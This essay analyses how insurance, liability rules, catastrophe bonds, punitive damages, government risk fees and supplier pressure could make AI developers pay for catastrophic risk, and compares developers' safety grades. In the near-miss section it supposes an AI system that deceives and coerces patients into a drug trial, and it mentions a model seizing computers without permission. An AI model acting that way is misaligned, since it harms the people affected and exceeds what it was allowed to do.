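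Insurance also works best when clients have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost certainly pay between $70 million and $130 million. But if all the clients use the same AI model and lose money only when it fails, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average is $100 million either way, but premiums can safely cover the claims only in the first case. *The coverage gap*, an article about insurers and AI, cites Aon's Kevin Kalinich as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but could not price thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one widely used model.

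Customers have even less evidence to judge by than insurers, because a dangerous developer can have the same clean record as a careful one. Customers notice when a chatbot insults someone, so a developer can improve its reputation by fixing that, but they can't see when it lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

Many victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. According to Weil, manufacturers can pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products without compromising the tests because the people who buy a product are usually the people it could hurt, so they want strict testing. A rogue AI model, by contrast, could attack a company that had never bought it.

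Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue the developer, pay the damages or switch to a competitor. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that even governments could not pay for it.

### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

The economist Steven Shavell gave the classic account of judgment-proof companies and people, whose liability can exceed everything they own plus their insurance (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986). According to Shavell (2005), they take too little care and do dangerous things too often.

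The law can require such a company to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurances*, found that an asset requirement benefits society only when the victims are not the company's customers. Compulsory insurance, as in Trout's plan, makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are.

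There is evidence that requiring insurance works for ordinary industrial accidents. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites, examines an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. Small producers' environmental records improved, and some of the worst producers left the business. But an insurer can easily afford to cover an oil spill from a small well.

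### A $300 million precaution

In an example with invented figures, a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm to strangers. A new safety practice would cost $300 million a year and reduce that chance to 0.5%. It would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm each year, so society would gain far more than the practice costs.

The developer can lose no more than its $50 billion in assets. Halving the risk of that loss is worth $250 million a year, which is less than the practice costs, so a developer that cares only about money won't adopt it.

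Its incentive to limit the damage is even weaker. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion without making the disaster less likely. The system would also be worth $5 billion a year to society, but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way. Writing in Noema magazine about an AI system that kills a million people, Weil argued that once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

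Now suppose the developer buys $20 billion of liability insurance, and the insurer prices it perfectly. The premium is $200 million a year without the practice and $100 million with it. That saving alone would not cover the cost of the practice. But a $1 trillion disaster would use up both the policy and the developer's own assets, so the developer also saves by lowering the risk to those assets. Together, the two savings come to $350 million, just enough to cover the practice. If the practice cost $400 million, the developer would still decline it, even though society would gain more than ten times the cost.

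For accidents that cause $20 billion of harm or less, this insurance adds no incentive to reduce the risk, because the developer could have paid for the harm itself. Even without insurance, halving the risk would save it the same $100 million on average. The example also assumes that an insurer can tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk, which would be very hard in practice.

### How much insurers and developers could pay

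The $20 billion figure is Trout's estimate of the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, were in the low billions. Some companies hold several policies, but he thought their total cover was certainly no more than $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion claim would use up nearly all of it. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

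Trout examined developers' finances in mid-2025 and was confident that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion judgment. He thought a judgment that size could bankrupt many of the start-ups, though OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money if the disaster did not frighten their investors. He considered xAI less likely to go bankrupt because it owned valuable equipment and the world's richest man backed it.

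Anthropic's cash would now cover such a judgment several times over, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised more than that when it went public. OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to assess because it is still private. Such a judgment might still bankrupt smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral.

Trout thinks Altman and Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident, because the race for customers influences them more. This is a fair argument about a $20 billion accident, but no developer could pay the full damages from a $1 trillion one. A high share price does not change that, because the shares would collapse after the disaster. In a bankruptcy, victims would also have to compete with the company's other creditors, such as its suppliers of computing power.

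### Ways to make developers pay for more of the risk

Governments and scholars have suggested several ways around these limits. The table applies some of them to the imaginary developer, assuming that everyone involved can judge the risk perfectly.

| Arrangement | What the developer has at stake | Yearly saving from the $300 million practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Its own $50 billion | $250 million |
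| Commercial insurance | Its own $50 billion and the premium on $20 billion of cover | $350 million |
| Nuclear-style cap | No more than $16 billion | At most $80 million |
| Catastrophe bond | Its own $50 billion and interest on a $100 million bond | About $253 million |
| Shared liability | Its own $50 billion, plus $50 billion from each of four rivals | $250 million for the developer and $1 billion for its rivals |
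| Damages for near misses | The expected cost of the disasters it risks | Up to $5 billion |
| Government fee | The expected cost of the disasters it risks | $5 billion |

Only the last two make the developer pay for most of the risk, and neither exists yet.

### Nuclear power and terrorism

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States, is the best-known attempt to insure against an industrial catastrophe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each nuclear site has $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total cover at $15.5 billion, which a 5% surcharge can raise to just over $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that,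 and Congress decides whether victims should get more.

Insurers do price the first $500 million. Their inspectors visit each site and can add a surcharge to its premium, and Trout reports that these surcharges tend to match the regulator's safety findings. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is only about $1.1 million a year, so an operator paying that much could eliminate every danger and save no more than the cost of employing a few engineers. Operators pay nothing for the second layer until an accident has happened.

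The government used to charge nuclear operators a fee for extra protection, calculated by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout notes that the only precaution this could encourage was building a smaller plant.

The system has handled one serious accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available from the first layer. No accident has yet required money from the second layer.

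Giving AI developers the same cap could make them less careful. Nuclear operators would not build plants without the cap, but AI developers are already building models without one. If the law limited the hypothetical developer's liability to $16 billion, it would have less than a third of its original incentive to adopt the safety practice.

Terrorism insurance relies even more on taxpayers. After the 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Banks often refuse to lend to uninsured projects, so major construction stalled. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest losses with insurers. The Act limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, although Weil points out that Congress could raise the limit.

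This made insurance available again, but the government charges insurers nothing in advance for its share of the risk, so that share has no price. Free protection is easier to defend for terrorism than it would be for AI, because the owner of an office tower buys terrorism cover as a potential victim and did not create the danger. An AI developer creates the danger it would be insured against, and free protection would let it leave taxpayers to pay for its carelessness.

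### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to share the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes with investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them interest every year. If a defined AI disaster happened, the fund would pay for some of the damage and the investors would lose their money. Part of the interest rate would depend on an independent index of safety practices, so a careful developer would pay less.

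The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year but, because the danger is so uncertain, would demand interest of 10% to 14%. Such a high rate would make safety more valuable, since a developer that halved the expected loss would save five to seven cents a year on each dollar of cover.

But the bonds would provide little money compared with the cost of a catastrophe. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide between $350 million and $500 million of cover in total, at most 0.05% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still be no more than 0.5%.

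Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely lowers the value of their other investments. An AI disaster probably would, because many of them own technology shares that would fall. Some could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

The event that makes investors pay is also hard to define. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model taking control of computers without permission, would be quick to confirm but might not reflect how much harm the model had done. Using total losses across the industry would avoid arguments over blame, but careful developers' bonds would pay out because of another developer's mistake.

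AI Frontiers suggests that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, it would probably mean that AI was more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. But the refusal might only mean that investors didn't trust the safety index. A bond also can't put a price on extinction, because an investor who lost money in that event would be no worse off than one who hadn't.

### Damages for near misses

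Weil wants courts to charge developers for disasters that nearly happened. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces patients into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. The developer can easily compensate these patients. But the case also shows that it released a system that would deceive and coerce people and might have done something far worse. Weil would add punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, to cover the risk of that larger disaster.

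He gives a formula for the amount each victim should receive in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.
- CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is all the harm that the developer could be expected to cause and compensate.
- EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of this across all injuries.

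Suppose that N is $10 billion and CT is $100 million. A victim who lost $10 million, a tenth of CT, would receive a tenth of N, or $1 billion. If preventing this kind of injury did only half as much as average to prevent a catastrophe, the award would be $500 million. A developer would therefore gain little by preventing small accidents in ways that didn't reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

This is the only proposal here that uses courts to make developers pay for the risk of extinction. Weil says that if a system carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, its developer should pay a millionth of the value of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million (an illustrative figure), the penalty would be $80 billion. The imaginary developer could not pay that, so even the penalty for a near miss can be too large to collect.

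The damages also work only if near misses happen fairly often. For the developer to pay an average of $10 billion a year, it would owe about $20 billion per near miss if they occurred every two years, but $200 billion if they occurred every 20 years, which would bankrupt it. Weil accepts, in a discussion of his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the proposal would not work well if developers expected few warnings before a catastrophe. He also accepts that it might encourage developers to get rid of the warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe, which is why he puts so much weight on EP.

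American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and none has based them on a disaster that did not happen. The award in the example is also 100 times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Trout adds that juries' estimates of the danger would vary wildly, and that a developer might find better lawyers a safer investment than better safeguards.

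Weil replies that any programme to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, even if nobody writes it down. This is true, but a regulator can order a sensible precaution without deciding whether the danger is one in a thousand or one in a million. Under Weil's formula, the difference between those estimates would change the award a thousandfold.

### A government fee

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes that developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. A developer would owe the government a fee, based on the expected harm, each time it trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power. The imaginary developer would pay $10 billion a year, or $5 billion if it adopted the safety practice. The government would promise to cover the damage from a disaster. That promise would be worthless if humanity went extinct, but the fee would still encourage developers to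 guard against extinction. Trout describes the scheme as insurance and accepts that it amounts to a tax on risk.

Officials would need a good estimate of the danger. Trout would ask independent experts and developers, and use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. It pays a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of the experts say the risk is above 1%, but on average they predicted that only 20% would say so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

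Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout proposes letting officials ignore a developer's own answers when they set its fee, and fining companies that collude to lie.

Honest experts can still be wrong, and they disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or higher. A fee proportional to that chance would be five times as large at 25% as at 5%.

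Trout would spend the money on safety research, adding the most to projects that several developers supported. Under his formula, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million in total, while a project to which a single developer gave $4 million would get no extra money. The formula is meant to fund research that every developer would use but none wants to pay for alone.

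### When one developer's disaster hurts the others

Developers may have another reason to prevent a catastrophe, even one they would not cause themselves, because it could turn the public against the whole AI industry. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, which had that effect on the nuclear industry.

Nuclear companies realised that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase that became the title of Joseph Rees's book about them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. It mostly relies on peer pressure, but it can be ruthless. According to Trout, it once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Its inspections now also affect what plants pay to the industry's mutual insurer.

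Companies can also protect a shared reputation by hiding problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to end the case, and they settled.

A shared reputation also gives each company a reason to leave safety work to others. Suppose that a disaster at any of five developers would cost each of them $20 billion in lost business, and that a joint inspection programme costing $150 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of disaster by half a percentage point. The programme would save each developer an average of $100 million a year, so none would pay for it alone. Together they would save $500 million a year, which is more than the programme costs, but each would gain most if the other four paid for it.

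Even developers with good intentions could release a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose five developers each want what is best for humanity, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous new kind of model is safe to release. If they decide independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers could avoid some of these mistakes by checking each other's evidence before a release.

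AI developers will probably find cooperation harder than nuclear operators did. Most American power companies had local monopolies, so they rarely lost customers to each other. AI developers can gain from a rival's troubles, as Anthropic did when people deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. They would suffer together only if the public blamed AI in general, which seems likely after a catastrophe but much less likely after an ordinary scandal. Trout sees the beginnings of a nuclear-style safety body in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but thinks it is still very far from being one.

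Friedman would use the law to strengthen this common interest. If a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, its rivals would have to pay the rest, in proportion to how risky they were. In the example, four rivals with $50 billion each would together save $1 billion a year if the developer adopted the $300 million practice, so they would have good reason to press for it or even fund it. To discourage carelessness, Friedman would normally make the guilty company spend everything it had before the others paid anything.

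He suggests measuring riskiness by computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to check, but a developer that tested its models more thoroughly would not owe any less. Five developers with $50 billion each could together pay only a quarter of a $1 trillion loss.

The nuclear industry's history suggests that shared liability may not be enough. Congress made reactor owners jointly responsible for large accidents in 1975, but the owners created their safety institute only after the Three Mile Island accident. Even then, peer pressure worked partly because the federal regulator could take away a plant's licence. American AI developers need no such licence, although the government came close to using that kind of power in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline.

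## Can less careful developers avoid the pressure?

A licensing requirement applies to every developer in a country, but customers, investors and insurers can influence only the developers that want to deal with them. A less careful developer may be able to do well by dealing only with those who don't object to its practices.

### Who lags, and on what

The most detailed comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers from public documents and a questionnaire until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each developer in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

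| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | One weakness the reviewers noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Loosened its commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Unclear who could halt a release against executives' wishes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Enforced an agreement not to criticise it |
| Z.ai | D | D- | No published safety framework |
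| Alibaba | D- | D- | No published safety framework |
| xAI | D | F | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No published safety framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No published safety framework |

Z.ai is a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. xAI has a safety framework, but it doesn't link bad test results to release decisions. Even the leaders skip some practices. None of the nine developers ran human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do harm, for the flagship models the institute examined.

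The institute hopes its grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026). That pressure has had little visible effect on most low scorers. Of the five that also had low grades in December, Meta improved, Alibaba stayed the same, and xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. Only Meta shows a clear upward trend. It failed in 2024, according to a forum post relaying *IEEE Spectrum*'s report on the first edition. Stocktwits reported that DeepSeek and Z.ai failed in the summer of 2025, so their improvement that December did not last.

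A lower grade can mean that a company has become more secretive rather than less careful. xAI did not return the questionnaire this time, though it always had before. It already had an F for current harms in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), so the image scandal described below can't have lowered its overall grade through that category. Its grade for sharing information fell from C to D, and its governance grade fell from D to F.

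The index has other limits. The institute can't judge how well developers protect their models from theft, because developers rarely disclose their protections. One of the 37 indicators counts whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a policy opinion rather than a safety practice. Chinese companies work under rules that depend less on voluntary publication. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules, but a company that follows them without publishing much may still look worse than it is.

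Other rankings are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit that updated its ratings in July 2026, examines only published safety frameworks. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess those frameworks, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation. When the institute published its index, AI Lab Watch, which covers more practices, had not been updated since September 2025.

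### How buyers sort themselves

Buyers who care about safety may choose careful developers. Less careful developers can still sell to other buyers, including people who want a low price, few restrictions, a model they can run themselves or a supplier that shares their politics.

Some low-scoring developers advertise to these segments. xAI gave Grok's image and video tools a "spicy" mode for adult material, and it has promised to supply armed forces "without ideological constraints". Mistral, which came last in the index, tells defence customers that Europe should not depend on foreign AI. A French ministry that wants a European model has few alternatives, whatever grade Mistral gets.

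Suppose, with invented figures, that cautious buyers bring the developers that serve them $8 billion a year in profit, and all other buyers bring in $6 billion. Cautious buyers insist on safety practices that cost a developer $2 billion a year. The other buyers prefer a model made without those practices because it refuses fewer requests.

If one developer adopts the practices and its only rival doesn't, each gets one group of buyers and makes $6 billion after any spending on the practices. If the rival adopts them too, they split all the buyers evenly and make $5 billion each, so the rival loses $1 billion by becoming more careful.

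The careful developer also loses $1 billion. This is a problem for the idea of a race to the top, because a developer that cared only about profit would prefer its rival to stay careless. The economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton explained a similar effect in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982). In their model, two companies can both make a profit if they sell different levels of quality, but if they sell the same quality, they cut prices until neither makes a profit.

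If cautious buyers in this example were worth more than $10 billion, the laggard would earn more by adopting the practices and competing for them, and the market would no longer divide.

### xAI after the image scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to one estimate.

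Most of the victims were third parties who had not chosen to use Grok, and governments reacted faster than customers. Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January.

X changed the product within days. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that the company promised to stop Grok "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. Ofcom called the changes a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The promise left users in other countries with a less restricted product.

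The changes didn't fully work either. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

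Regulators have been slow to punish the company. By December, the European Commission had not decided its case against X, and Ofcom had made no finding. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools had just taken effect. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not examine the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images early in its investigation, because British law did not cover that. But Ofcom has had one clear success. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the company fixed its age checks immediately when the regulator found that some unverified accounts could still see pornography on X. Ofcom's power to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue probably helped.

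The scandal did some harm to SpaceX. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026) reported that SpaceX warned in its prospectus that inquiries into Grok's images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". The company also set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), although only part of that money relates to Grok. Even the whole sum is less than 7% of what SpaceX's AI business took in during the third quarter of 2026.

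Investors took part in xAI's funding round in January and SpaceX's share sale in June. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that, before the sale, SOC Investment Group criticised SpaceX for leaving out of its filing a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. In its letter, the group asked whether xAI's assets had lost value, a concern about shareholders' losses rather than harm to the people xAI's products affect.

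The American government remained a customer too. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks, the Associated Press reported. He valued a supplier that imposed few restrictions, and six weeks later his department broke with Anthropic over the restrictions it imposed.

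### Anthropic's payments to SpaceX

SpaceX also earns a great deal from Anthropic, a developer with a much better safety reputation. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees at the start, for computing power at the Colossus data centres that xAI built.

That comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times xAI's own annual revenue, which PitchBook estimated at $3.2 billion in June. According to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026), SpaceX's AI business brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter. At the full rate, Anthropic's payments would make up about half of that quarterly revenue. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX.

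This income doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of Grok. A bank that chooses Claude because it distrusts xAI may still send some of its money to xAI's owner, SpaceX. The company can spend that money on training Grok, as long as it keeps enough computing power for itself.

The contract could also give Anthropic some influence over xAI, since either company can end it with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that a hurried move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, while SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year unless it found another tenant. In principle, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless xAI tested its models more thoroughly, though there is no public sign that it has. SpaceX could also threaten to end the contract, and Anthropic probably needs the capacity badly, since it is renting from a direct competitor.

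### Meta and its advertising income

Meta can afford to lose customers for its AI models, because advertising supplied nearly all of its roughly $200 billion of revenue in 2025. The institute's reviewers mention a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, an amount smaller than the company's revenue for one day.

Advertisers could in theory apply the pressure instead, but Meta has millions of them. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech. Facebook's revenue for that quarter still grew 22%, because the protesters accounted for a small share of its sales and many soon returned. If Meta skipped a test for biological weapons risks, fewer companies would probably protest, since their advertisements would not appear beside anything offensive.

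Yet Meta is the low scorer that has improved. The reviewers credited it with running more tests, describing threats in more detail and paying outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The institute notes that Meta and four other developers published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those deadlines explain the timing better than customer pressure does. Meta may also have come to need more outside capital, since it was reportedly considering a share sale.

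Advertising income could also make a company more careful. Meta could postpone a model for six months and still pay its staff, while a start-up that relies on subscriptions might not be able to. The same income protects Meta from criticism, so a lot depends on what Zuckerberg, who controls the shareholder vote, wants to do.

### Models that anyone can download

Customers have even less influence over a developer whose models they can download. A hospital that copies an open-weight model onto its own computers doesn't pay the developer or send it data, and may never contact it. If the hospital later learns that the developer skipped its safety tests, it can delete the model, but the developer loses no revenue.

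The developer also loses the ability to see who is using the model, block a criminal or withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. Users can train a downloaded model further to remove its safeguards. One of the institute's indicators is whether developers prevent such tampering. Preventing it is much easier when the model stays on the developer's own servers.

Insurers have the same problem as customers. The hospital's insurer might charge more or refuse coverage because the model makes mistakes, but either would affect the hospital far more than the developer. A court could try to hold the developer directly liable, but an American victim may struggle to collect damages from a company whose assets are in China. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A company that gives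 a model away would have no sales revenue from it to help cover the damages.

Some buyers choose these models out of caution. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to trust a developer with patients' records. Many businesses worried about trusting Anthropic with their data under its 30-day storage rule. Concern about privacy can therefore lead a cautious buyer to a developer that does very little to protect strangers.

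The best open-weight models are now quite close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, has the strongest open-weight model but is not among the nine developers in the safety index, so it faces no pressure from a bad grade.

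Open-weight developers still need money. Many sell access to models hosted on their own servers, and Alibaba rents out cloud computing, so customers can withhold revenue from them. Big companies also want more than a model, and PitchBook points out that open-weight models come without the integration and support that keep customers spending more than $1 million a year.

### Laggards that want business customers

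A less careful developer that wants those customers has to pass their checks. At the end of December 2025, as the image scandal was growing, xAI launched versions of Grok for businesses. VentureBeat reported that xAI promised not to train on business customers' data and offered large customers control over their own encryption keys. xAI was competing for paying businesses with these protections while it was failing to protect the people in the photographs.

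Alibaba is somewhat better evidence for the optimists. It sells cloud services to businesses and has safety staff in both its model team and its main security team. The institute's reviewers praised it for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave, which could help outsiders as well as customers. But Mistral also sells to businesses, and it scored lower than Alibaba in four of the six areas and no better in the other two.

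Competing for business customers therefore seems to push laggards mainly towards the practices that appear in purchasing questionnaires. In the earlier example, cautious buyers insisted on the whole $2 billion set of practices. If they insisted only on $300 million of data protection, the laggard could pay for that and skip the rest.

### Suppliers that serve everyone

A supplier that both careful and careless developers need can make segmentation much harder. Suppose the laggard in the earlier example reached all its users through an app store that accepted only developers with the full set of safety practices. The laggard would then make $5 billion with the practices and nothing without them, so it would adopt them even if none of its users cared.

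Payment companies have used this kind of power before. In December 2020, after the *New York Times* reported that Pornhub carried videos of child abuse, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site. Within days Pornhub suspended millions of videos from unverified users. The site needed the same card networks as other businesses, so Visa and Mastercard could put pressure on it even though its viewers had not demanded a change.

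Apple and Google faced a similar choice in January 2026, when three American senators asked them to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk's company dealt with the images. The apps stayed available. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. A supplier may find it easier to act under such an order, since its competitors have to obey as well.

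Cloud hosts can check open-weight models before they offer them. Microsoft said it tested DeepSeek's R1 model for safety before adding it to its cloud service in January 2025. This protects some of Microsoft's customers, but anyone a host refuses can still download the model and run it elsewhere. Cloud hosts also have little power over xAI, which has its own data centres.

Lenders may have more influence over SpaceX in the next few years. Gerut cites a forecast that its debt will grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, partly because AI data centres are expensive. A group of banks could require outside evaluation as a condition of a loan. They would have a financial reason to do so only if they thought an accident might stop SpaceX from repaying them. SpaceX could also repay them from its rocket and satellite internet businesses.

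All these suppliers earn money from less careful developers, so they usually need a strong reason to turn one away. The best-known cases of suppliers doing so involve images that anyone can recognise as wrong. An app store has no comparable way to see that a developer has stopped testing whether its model can help design a virus. Suppliers can also use their power badly, for example by dropping a developer because a government dislikes its politics.

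### Whether caution hands the lead to others

Pressure that reaches only careful developers could make matters worse by slowing them while less careful ones continue. For example, a careful developer might be four months ahead of a less careful rival when its staff and customers persuade it to spend three more months on testing. If the rival keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to one month. A second three-month delay would put the rival two months ahead.

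But laggards often learn from the leader. They can train on its models' answers, read its research and hire its staff. If half of a laggard's progress came from the leader, a three-month delay by the leader would also slow the laggard by about six weeks, and the lead would shrink from four months to two and a half. Nobody knows the actual share, and it surely differs between companies.

Careful developers have not lost the lead so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest safety grades and also make the strongest models on sale. When the institute chose companies for its index in April, DeepSeek did not have a model among the ten most capable. This is weak evidence that caution does little to hold a company back, because a rich company can pay for both better models and more testing. The leaders have also avoided the forms of caution that would set them back most,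 such as a long pause.

Delaying a model's training can leave defenders less time to prepare than limiting who can use it at first. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and a downloadable model might be able to do the same about six months later. Software companies can use that time to repair the flaws. If the leading developer delays training by three months and open-weight developers don't slow down, the companies have only about three months. They keep all six if the leader finishes the model on time but at first gives access only to trusted defenders. Better security can also protect a lead, since a laggard that steals a model catches up at once.

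Less careful developers can also weaken their rivals' standards without overtaking them. According to the institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in weakening or abandoning promises to pause unilaterally. All four also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. They now compete for defence work with xAI and Mistral, which have two of the three lowest grades.
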